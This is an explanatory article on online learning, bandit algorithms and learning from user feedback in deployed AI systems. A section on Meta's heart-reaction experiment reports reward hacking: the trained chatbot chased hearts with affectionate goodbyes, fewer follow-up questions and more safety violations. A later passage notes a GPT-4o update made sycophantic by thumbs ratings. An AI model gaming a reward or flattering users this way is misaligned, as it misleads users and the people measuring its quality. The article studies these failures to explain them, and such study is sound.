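# Learning from live feedback: online learning and human-supervised reinforcement learning in deployed systems

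## How a system learns while it is making decisions

Online learning is machine learning in which decisions and updates alternate, so that each decision can use the feedback on earlier ones. In the more familiar arrangement, engineers collect data, train a model, test it and release it, and the model then stays the same. An online learner keeps changing after release. A news site that picks headlines and counts clicks can work this way, and so can a shop that adjusts its prices, a robot whose operator corrects its grip, or a chatbot whose makers retrain it on users' reactions. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the mathematics to a 1933 paper by Thompson and to the problem of medical trials, where doctors want to find out which drug works better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

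Many of the methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. In human-supervised reinforcement learning, the scores come from people's judgments.

### One turn of the cycle

An assistant in a text editor can suggest an ending for the sentence someone is typing, which the writer can accept by pressing a key, or it can show nothing. The situation is the text so far. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it often gives each possible action a probability. For example, when the writer is halfway through a greeting, the policy might show a suggestion half of the time.

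This time it shows a suggestion, and the writer either accepts it or types on. The designers have to turn that feedback into a number, the reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post about a code editor's completion feature, describes a simple scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The designers chose that threshold, and other rewards would give a different one.

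Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number, θ, for this kind of situation and shows a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. After each decision, a policy gradient method changes θ by a step size, times the reward, times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. For "show", that slope is 1 minus the current probability, here 0.5. With a step size of 1, an accepted suggestion moves θ from 0 to 0.375, and the next writer who starts a greeting has a 59% chance of seeing a suggestion. A rejection moves θ to −0.125 and the chance to 47%. Real systems take much smaller steps and adjust many more numbers, but they repeat the same cycle of situation, decision, feedback, reward, and update.

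If the assistant shows nothing, the reward is 0, θ doesn't change, and the system doesn't learn whether the writer would have liked the suggestion. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback, where the system observes only the reward for the action it chose. An investor who buys one stock, by contrast, can also see the prices of the others in the newspaper. The assistant's case is slightly different because showing a suggestion reveals the rewards for both actions (hiding always earns 0), while hiding one reveals nothing. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) distinguishes this case from ordinary bandit feedback and gives its traditional name, "apple tasting", which refers to the fact that you learn about an apple only if you bite it.

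The assistant sometimes has to show a suggestion that looks unpromising, partly to learn about it, which is called exploration. Bandit algorithms limit exploration, and their designers measure the lost reward as regret, which is the shortfall compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight.

### Data that depend on the decisions

A model that learns from a fixed dataset of 10,000 old greetings, each with the ending its writer typed, is given the right answer for every example, and its performance on one example doesn't affect which comes next. The live assistant, by contrast, gets answers only where it shows suggestions, and each update changes where it shows them.

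The update rule also requires data from the current policy. According to the policy gradient theorem, the slope of the average reward equals the average of ∇log π(a|s) × R(s,a) over actions that the current policy picked, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward. Jain points out that the equality fails once the policy has changed and the data still come from its predecessor. Data from the version that the engineers are updating are on-policy, and data from any other version are off-policy. If the assistant showed half of its suggestions last week and now shows nine in ten, last week's log contains the wrong mix of decisions for updating the current version.

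On-policy training does not have to be live, though. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard form of this technique, in which the model writes new answers to prompts from a training set and a reward model (a second model that predicts the feedback an answer would receive) scores them. The answers are on-policy, but no user is present and the prompts do not depend on how well the model did.

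A system that learns from live data can make an early error that stops it from collecting the data needed to correct it. Suppose writers would accept 40% of suggestions in some situation. The assistant shows the first three, then continues only while the observed acceptance rate is at least the required 25%. The chance that the first three writers all decline is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If they do, the assistant stops showing suggestions there permanently, because it gets no more data to change its estimate. If its estimate is too high instead, the assistant keeps showing suggestions, and the rejections correct the estimate.

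The policy with the adjustable θ never stops learning completely, but it can learn very slowly. The average change in θ per decision, again with a step size of 1, is π(1 − π)(p − 0.25), where π is the probability of showing a suggestion. With p at 40%, the average change is 0.0375 when π is 50%. If a run of bad luck has pushed π down to 1%, the change is only about 0.0015, so recovery starts about 25 times slower.

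*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a system that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts can keep making the same mistake. Its example is a bank that sees repayment only on the loans it approves. The bank uses a "greedy" learner, which refits its model to all the outcomes seen so far and approves every applicant who scores above a cutoff. The learner starts with a set of randomly drawn cases whose outcomes are known. One case in ten belongs to a group that has nothing in common with the rest and lies just above the cutoff. Noise in the starting data can put the group's estimate below the cutoff. The bank then stops lending to the group, so it never sees the repayments that would correct the estimate. Each wrong refusal adds little to the loss, because the group is only just worth lending to, but the expected total loss grows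 in proportion to the number of rounds.

The error can also be very large. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mostly studies populations that change in response to a model, but one of its examples produces a large error without any such change. In this example, every applicant for a loan would repay, and nine in ten are of one type. The model has one adjustable number, between 0 and a fixed ceiling, and raising it lowers the majority's scores and raises the minority's. If the bank could learn from everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be 0. But at any setting above 0, the bank rejects the majority, sees only the minority repay, and raises the number to the ceiling at its next retraining. With a ceiling of 3, the model then gives the majority a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

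These cases are constructed, and the problem is sometimes less severe in practice. An early remedy reverses some refusals at random, but Jiang and colleagues report that Sculley found it less effective for spam filtering than being greedy. Their own remedy approves a case if the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty clears the cutoff, and it beat the usual methods on their benchmark datasets. How much evidence a system should gather from cases it would otherwise refuse depends on the application, but if it gathers none, it can't detect this kind of mistake from its own data.

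### How often the system changes, and what changes

The assistant with one θ can update after each interaction. This approach suits small models, but each update should be small because a single keypress is weak evidence.

Developers can update larger models every few hours, using batches of user reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding model. They turn users' responses into rewards, update the model's weights, test the result and release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model). They want a short cycle so that the data stay close to on-policy (produced by the same version of the model that is being trained), and large batches because the signal is noisy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for code completion, which ends by comparing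 the new model's acceptance rate with the old one's.

In the slowest systems, the model changes only when its developer releases a new one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. That gap of more than four months gives a rough idea of how long new information takes to reach users in a released model, though feedback may follow a different timetable.

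Systems differ in what they update as well as how often. An update may change the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and every user then gets the altered model. It may instead leave those weights fixed and adjust a small add-on, or a few parameters kept for each user. The best-known add-on, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), puts a small set of trainable weights on top of the fixed ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is good for small modifications but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. A system can also leave all the weights unchanged, save notes as text and give the model the relevant ones next time. Notes can change after every interaction, even with a very large model. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) usually can't be done that often. Van Duijn, van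 der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, judge that for most applications it would not finish before the user noticed a delay, even with LoRA.

Writers disagree about whether saving notes counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to weights, while *Learning on the Job* (2026) speaks of "continual learning" in agents whose weights never change. The wider usage is more practical here, provided the feedback leaves something behind that alters later decisions. Changes to weights, add-ons and notes all qualify, and so does a new release shaped partly by reactions to the old one. A correction that the model follows only for the rest of one conversation does not qualify because, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes, the improvement is gone once the feedback is no longer in the model's context, the text it is given.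 A false complaint can do harm in a note much as it can in the weights, but the note is far easier to find and delete.

### Users and supervisors

People may give feedback while trying to do something else. Someone writing an email accepts a suggested phrase or keeps typing in order to finish the email, and the assistant's builders interpret that choice as a judgment of the suggestion. This interpretation is often unreliable. The user may have ignored the suggestion because it was wrong, because they had already typed half of it, or because the phone rang. A chatbot's users respond in sentences, which should be clearer, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* warns that a single message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or provide no reliable basis for a lasting change.

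Supervisors teach the system by rating its decisions, correcting them or taking over, and they can work to an agreed standard. They cost money, so there are far fewer of them than users. Jain contrasts Cursor's use of live reactions with the usual practice in 2025, which relied on fixed datasets or paid labellers. Unlike users, supervisors can judge suggestions that the assistant decided to hide, which provides feedback missing from the assistant's own data. But they still have to guess what the user wants, and may approve of a suggestion that the person writing the email had no use for.

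### Why language models have learned in rounds

Most large language models learn in separate rounds before release, first from large amounts of text and then from feedback and selected examples. Their weights then stay fixed, and as Transformer explains, telling the model that it did well does not change them. This stops hostile users from teaching the model to be abusive, and it keeps the safety tests valid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is lost certification, because benchmark reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside sign-offs all refer to one particular set of weights. Training on something new can also make a model lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) describes a typical case in which fine-tuning improves a model's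 mathematics but worsens its creative writing and coding, because every skill shares the same weights. Training in rounds lets developers mix old material with new and check the old skills before anyone depends on the model.

How much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion on picking up a can. Some copies learned by imitating supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for success. At similar scores on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old skills, while those trained by imitation lost a good deal.

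A toy experiment shows their explanation most clearly. A small network was given handwritten digits and could answer an even digit with any even digit, or an odd digit with any odd one. Reinforcement rewarded every correct answer, so the network could keep giving the ones it already favoured, whereas imitation trained it on an arbitrary choice among them. Shenfeld and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the network's answer probabilities had moved from the original. A curve fitted to that distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. When they chose the labels to be as close as possible to the network's original probabilities, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement.

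Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to on-policy data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that in one 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuitry but taught the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting.

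These results are fairly encouraging for live learning, where ordinary use supplies fresh on-policy data. But Shenfeld and colleagues gave each model only one new task before measuring the damage. A deployed model that changes several times a day for months has many more chances to drift.

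## Choosing which reactions count as feedback

The writing assistant in the first example learned from whether writers accepted its suggestions. If its designers had counted something else, such as a thumbs-up, a written complaint, or whether the writer came back the next day, they would have ended up with a different assistant, because learning moves the policy towards whatever earns the reward. The main candidates compare roughly as follows.

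| Signal | How common | When it arrives | Who gives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reactions | Often under 1% of responses | Seconds or minutes | Users who care enough to click | What was good or bad about the response |
| Written complaints | A few per cent of messages or many more, depending on the definition | The next message | Users who keep trying | Users who give up |
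| Accepting or editing | Nearly every suggestion shown | Seconds, or longer for edits | Anyone who sees a suggestion | Whether the accepted text was right |
| Returning later | Every user | Days or weeks | Every user, but about the whole service | Which response made the difference |
| Verified outcomes | Only where someone can check | Seconds for a software test, months for a loan | A test, a record or an inspector | Whatever the check doesn't cover |

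### What each signal can show

Ratings are easy to collect but rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. In nine weeks the developers sent it about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. They reacted more often in their next messages. A general-purpose language model found a positive or, more often, negative tone in about 8% of all messages, and its labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

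Estimates of how often people give written feedback vary widely with the definition. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked about a hundred conversations message by message and found feedback in most of the later messages. But they also counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification, and many of their conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had marked as containing feedback.

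A complaint is useful because it can specify what to change. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to revise unsatisfactory answers from real conversations, with or without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided whether the problem was fixed, and on these conversations it agreed with human checkers only modestly better than chance. But the complaint also helped when the researchers planted the errors themselves, and in those cases the judge and the humans agreed well.

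Repairing one answer is easier than improving a model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first set aside about half of the complaints because they reflected one person's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on revised answers and got better results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that praise can be a poor guide, since some users praised a model for answering requests that it should have refused. (People also thank an assistant politely for work that failed.)

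Accepting a suggestion is a much more frequent signal, but Nam and colleagues point out that it suits autocomplete better than chat, where users often have nothing to accept. An edit shows which part the user changed, but the user may simply have had a new idea. Return visits can be tracked in any product, but they don't show why users come back. In the Google study, the correlation between a developer's average tone in one four-week period and their return in the next was only 0.15.

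None of these signals proves that the response was correct. A developer may be unhappy with a right answer they don't understand, or happy with a subtly wrong one. A verified outcome can reveal both mistakes, but it may come late and cover only some decisions, as repayment does in the earlier lending example.

Behaviour can be more useful than ratings even when both come from the same customers. The classic example, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), used translation models that are now dated. It examined 148,000 star ratings from customers of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), though the experts hardly agreed with each other either. Training directly on the customers'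 stars worked no better than training on randomly shuffled stars. The customers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the sale rather than the translation.

The researchers then rewarded the model for using a searcher's words in a translated title when that person had searched in Spanish and clicked the title. The share of search words that appeared in the translations rose from 46% to 68%, and BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, rose from 28.4 to 34.5. Most of this gain came from training on the logged translations, since training on them without the search words reached 63% and 34.4. Using the search words added about five percentage points to the first measure and almost nothing to BLEU.

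### Why silence is not a neutral vote

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 are good. One in a hundred people who get a good answer click thumbs-up, and one in twenty who get a bad one click thumbs-down. The log contains 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so the measured approval rate is 44%, even though 80% of the answers are good. If q is the share of good answers, r₊ the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-up, and r₋ the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-down, the measured approval rate is qr₊ / (qr₊ + (1 − q)r₋). It equals q only when r₊ and r₋ are equal.

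Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. Collecting more ratings doesn't help. The same 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down would appear if only 4,000 answers were good, 2% of the people who got good answers clicked thumbs-up, and about 1.7% of those who got bad ones clicked thumbs-down.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment where estimated quality was 34% from the raw ratings and 83% after correction. Their own method groups interactions by topic, estimates the quality of each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic instead of their share of the ratings. On simulated feedback, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. But it needed a rough assumption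 about how often users click thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Similar methods without that assumption were off by 22 to 33 points.

Feedback can also skew positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the thumbs ratings on Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, but cautions that the people who click are self-selected. On eBay, over 99% of feedback was once positive, and *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* finds that traders were more likely to post when satisfied. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* gives two reasons for unhappy buyers to keep quiet: complaining takes more effort than doing nothing, and at least one seller had sued a buyer over negative feedback.

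A system that treats silence as approval would therefore have missed many bad sales on eBay, and one that treats it as disapproval would penalise most of the good answers in the example above. The safest way to learn what silence means in a particular product is to check a random sample of interactions, including unrated ones.

### Why clicks are safer as comparisons

People click partly because of where an item appears. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) models the chance of a click on an item in position k as αₖR + βₖ, where R is the chance that a user prefers the item. The number αₖ reflects how many people look at that position, and βₖ accounts for people who click items they don't prefer because they trust the ranking. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 at the top of the page, and α is 0.2 and β is 0.01 in fifth place. Then an item that 30% of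 users prefer gets a click 28% of the time at the top, while an item that 80% prefer gets one only 17% of the time in fifth place.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), tracked people's eye movements during web searches and compared their clicks with human judgments of relevance. They found that clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgments but more dependable as relative ones. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably saw all three and preferred the third.

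Under this interpretation, a click can only count against results higher on the page, so the inferred preferences always oppose the order shown. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* notes that a learner could satisfy all of them by reversing the ranking. Randomising part of the display fixes this. If two neighbouring results are each shown in the upper position half the time, they have the same average α and β, and the difference between their click rates is the average α times the difference in preference.

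Designers can compare whole rankings in a similar way. Interleaving mixes the results of two rankings into one list and counts which ranking's results get more clicks. An A/B test instead shows each ranking to a different group of users. According to *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023), experiments have found interleaving 10 to 100 times more efficient than A/B testing, although some forms of interleaving are biased. A chatbot normally shows one answer, so to get a comparison its designers have to show two and ask users which is better.

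### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta went through the whole process with its chatbot, Meta AI, from choosing a signal to testing the result on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) required the signal to be frequent enough, to correlate with long-term satisfaction, and to be clearly positive or negative. They chose the heart reaction, which users can add by pressing and holding a response.

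Only about 0.1% of responses got a heart, but Meta AI had enough users to supply 100,000 examples. To check the second criterion, the researchers looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After the researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot at the start, hearts predicted this better than thumbs-up did. Thumbs-down predicted leaving. This is only a correlation, and people who like to give hearts may have come back anyway.

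The researchers then trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would get a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of them would have had one, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a response that the reward model scores at 50% has an actual chance of about 0.9%. The scores can still be used to rank responses because their order stays the same. The other 900,000 examples all counted as zero, including any that users had liked without reacting, so the reward model learned to predict hearts, a narrower measure than user satisfaction.

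It did predict hearts very well. For ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues compared the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often live users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the test could not show what would happen when a model was trained to do so.

They found out by training three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, with a further weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Users met one version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives these results:

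| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the gains are small. Per million responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the other two versions about 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the larger one from 18.7% to 37.4%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

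The helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments, fell by about 5% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights. The heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

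The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship. The model also learned to end conversations affectionately, with phrases like "bye, sending love!". Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

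This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. Hearts met all three of Meta's criteria, but the criteria didn't require the signal to depend on the quality of the answer. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then be rewarded only where it was a sensible reply.

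### Designing the buttons

The design of the feedback tool also affects what a reaction means. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's finding that a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to make a 2025 update of GPT-4o sycophantic. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. Twenty-four eBay employees then assessed the feedback tools of 12 products, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype.

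The users found thumbs easier than five stars, which one of them said had "too many shades of gray". But when the researchers described a harmful answer or a technical fault, some users ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, because they took the thumbs for a simple vote. They also disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the latest output or to the whole feature, but the training data will attach the vote to one response whatever the user meant. Users who saw the label "Unsafe" thought mainly of physical danger, and most did not realise that they could choose several options.

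Frik and colleagues recommend labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, followed by six to eight preset reasons, an "Other" option and a text box. All the details should be optional, because users who think they must explain their vote may leave without voting. They also recommend a separate way to report serious problems, a few seconds to withdraw a vote, and a clear explanation of who will see the feedback and how the company will use it. Many existing forms had no option for reporting bias or harm, which makes such reports less likely.

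These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them concerns usability. The participants acted out imagined problems, and the researchers did not measure whether their design leads to more feedback or a better model. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring the feedback itself. They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids to address them. Twenty people completed tasks with both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. The test was small, but it suggests that the interface partly causes vague complaints.

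### Choosing between a frequent weak signal and a rare strong one

Suppose a company's support assistant suggests fixes for faulty printers, and its designers want to know whether a new version solves more problems than the old one. In 40% of conversations the user clicks "done" or asks again, and this reaction matches the true outcome 60% of the time. The company also verifies the outcome for a random 0.5% of customers by phoning them a week later to check whether the printer works.

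If the old version solves 60% of problems and the new one 65%, the phone calls show a difference of 5 percentage points. When reactions are 60% accurate, the share of "done" reactions is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the share of problems solved, so it rises by only 1 point, from 52% to 53%.

A common rule of thumb is that each version needs 16p(1 − p)/d² observations, where p is the average rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The calls require about 1,500 observations per version, which takes 300,000 conversations to collect. The reactions are a weaker signal and require about 40,000, but they are so common that 100,000 conversations are enough, so they give an answer in a third of the time.

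This holds only if the errors are the same for both versions. Suppose the new version actually solves 55% of problems, but its warmer goodbye raises the share of users who click "done" by two points regardless of the result. The drop in quality lowers the share from 52% to 51%, and the goodbye raises it to 53%. The designers would have seen the same 53% if the new version had been five points better. Collecting more reactions would only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion, while the phone calls would show the drop in quality.

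With 600,000 conversations a month, split equally between the two versions, the company can tell which version is better in about ten days from the reactions and in a month from the calls. It can use the reactions to drop unpromising versions early, but it should wait for the calls before it makes a new version permanent. If it can keep only one of the two signals, it should keep the calls, even though they take longer, unless it has good evidence that the error in the reactions is the same for every version it plans to test.

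## Choosing actions while the best one is still unknown

The printer company in the last example gave each version of its assistant half of the conversations. If one version solves 65% of problems and the other 60%, then in a month of 600,000 conversations about 15,000 customers are left with a problem that the better version would have solved. The company could reduce that number by moving customers to the better version as evidence comes in, but if it moves everyone too early, it may settle on the wrong one. Bandit algorithms manage this trade-off. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, lists news recommendation, pricing and advertising among the uses of these algorithms at large technology companies.

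### Regret

Suppose there are K options, and option i has an average reward μᵢ that the learner doesn't know. Call the highest average μ* and the gap between it and option i's average Δᵢ. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define the regret after T decisions as

Tμ* − Σ μᵢ E[Nᵢ] = Σ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ],

where Nᵢ is the number of times the learner chose option i and E means the expected value. In the printer example, the company uses the worse version 300,000 times at a gap of 0.05, so its regret is 15,000.

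This definition assumes that each option has a fixed average reward. If rewards can vary in any way, regret is usually measured against the single option that would have earned the most over the rewards that actually occurred. Under either definition, a learner whose average regret per decision falls towards zero eventually does about as well, on average, as one that chose the best option every time.

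Some sensible-looking rules fail to achieve this. The "ε-greedy" rule picks the option with the best record most of the time and a random one in a fixed share of cases, say 10%. Because it never stops making those random choices, its total regret grows in proportion to T and its average regret does not shrink to zero.

### When the learner sees every result

The easiest case is when the learner finds out what every option would have earned. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who must decide how to divide his money among several friends who bet on horses for him. The paper's algorithm, Hedge, is a form of the multiplicative weights method.

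Hedge starts by giving every option a weight of 1. In each round it picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, receives the loss for every option, and multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and there are two options, the first with a loss of 1 and the second with a loss of 0. The first option's weight drops to 0.905, and its probability falls from 50% to 47.5%. After ten such rounds its probability is 27%.

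Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give a bound on the regret of Hedge that has a short proof. Let C be Hedge's total expected cost and C* the total cost of the best option, with every cost between −1 and 1 and η at most 1. In a round where Hedge's expected cost is c, the sum of all the weights shrinks at least to e^(−ηc + η²) times its old value. The sum started at K, so after T rounds it is at most K e^(−ηC + η²T). But it can't be smaller than the best option's own weight, which is e^(−ηC*). Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

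C − C* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

The first term is large when η is small, because Hedge then shifts weight to the best option slowly. The second term grows with η, because Hedge then changes its weights too much after a single round. Setting η to √(ln K / T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln K).

The average regret is then at most 2√(ln K / T), which goes to zero as T grows. With ten options, the bound on total regret is about 303 after 10,000 rounds and 3,035 after a million, so the bound on the average falls from 0.03 to 0.003. Increasing the number of options from ten to a thousand raises the bound by only 73%.

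The proof makes no assumption about where the costs come from. An opponent could even set them after seeing Hedge's probabilities, as long as the opponent doesn't know which option Hedge will draw. The guarantee depends on that draw being random. Arora and colleagues also describe a version that always follows the weighted majority of a group of experts. In the worst case, it makes about twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and no rule without randomness can avoid that factor of two.

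### UCB1

With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, so it also has to decide which options to test further. Suppose the printer company has two fixes for the same fault. Fix A has worked for 6 out of 10 customers, and fix B for 26 out of 40. B has the better record (65% against 60%), but the company knows much less about A.

UCB1, from Auer and colleagues' paper, handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. (The initials stand for "upper confidence bound".) It tries each option once, and from then on it chooses the option with the highest value of

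average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times it has chosen that option. At t = 50, the bonus is 0.88 for A and 0.44 for B. The totals are 1.48 and 1.09, so UCB1 tries A. Neither total is a possible success rate, but only their order matters. If A kept working 60% of the time, UCB1 would choose it about 23 times in a row before going back to B.

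The bonus is large so that an option's true average will very rarely lie above its total. For any given number of trials, the chance of this is at most 1/t⁴, or about one in six million at t = 50.

Auer and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each option's average never changes. They then prove that the regret after T decisions is at most

8 Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ,

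where the first sum covers only the options that are worse than the best. The main term comes from counting trials. After about 8 ln T / Δᵢ² trials of option i, its bonus is no more than half the gap, and UCB1 will then choose it again only if one of the averages is badly off. Each of those trials costs Δᵢ. The growth with ln T is as slow as possible, since Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that no method that reliably learns the best option can have regret that grows more slowly in the long run.

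The bound is less useful when the options have similar success rates. If the true success rates of the two fixes are 60% and 65%, the bound's main term is 160 ln T. Using the worse fix every time would lose only 0.05T successes on average, which is less than the bound until T reaches about 33,000.

Auer and colleagues got better results in simulations by adjusting the bonus to how much each option's rewards varied, although they could not prove a bound for that version. A form of ε-greedy that chooses randomly less often over time usually did best, but only when they tuned it to the problem. Its performance dropped quickly when it was poorly tuned, and a company that doesn't yet know its success rates can't tune it reliably.

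### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. When each result is either a success or a failure, the method uses a beta distribution to represent the uncertainty about each option's success rate. Under Beta(1,1), every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second.

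Fix A, with 6 successes and 4 failures, therefore has the distribution Beta(7,5), with a mean of 58%. Fix B has Beta(27,15), which has a mean of 64% and is much narrower. The algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and uses the fix with the higher number. This gives the next customer about a 36% chance of getting fix A, whereas UCB1 would choose A with certainty. If A is chosen and works, its distribution becomes Beta(8,5), and if it fails, Beta(7,6).

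The method comes from Thompson's 1933 paper, but it took almost eighty years to get a good theoretical guarantee. The first bound that grows with ln T came from Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. The next year, *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that the method reaches Lai and Robbins's limit for success-or-failure rewards. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved this in a different way, with a bound whose main term can be brought as close as one likes to

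ln T × Σ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ*),

where d(μᵢ, μ*) is the KL divergence between a success rate of μᵢ and one of μ*. A further term doesn't grow with T, but it gets larger as the main term approaches the limit. They also proved a bound of order √(KT ln T) that doesn't depend on the gaps. Both results assume fixed success rates and immediate feedback. They don't require the true rates to come from a uniform distribution, which is only the algorithm's starting point.

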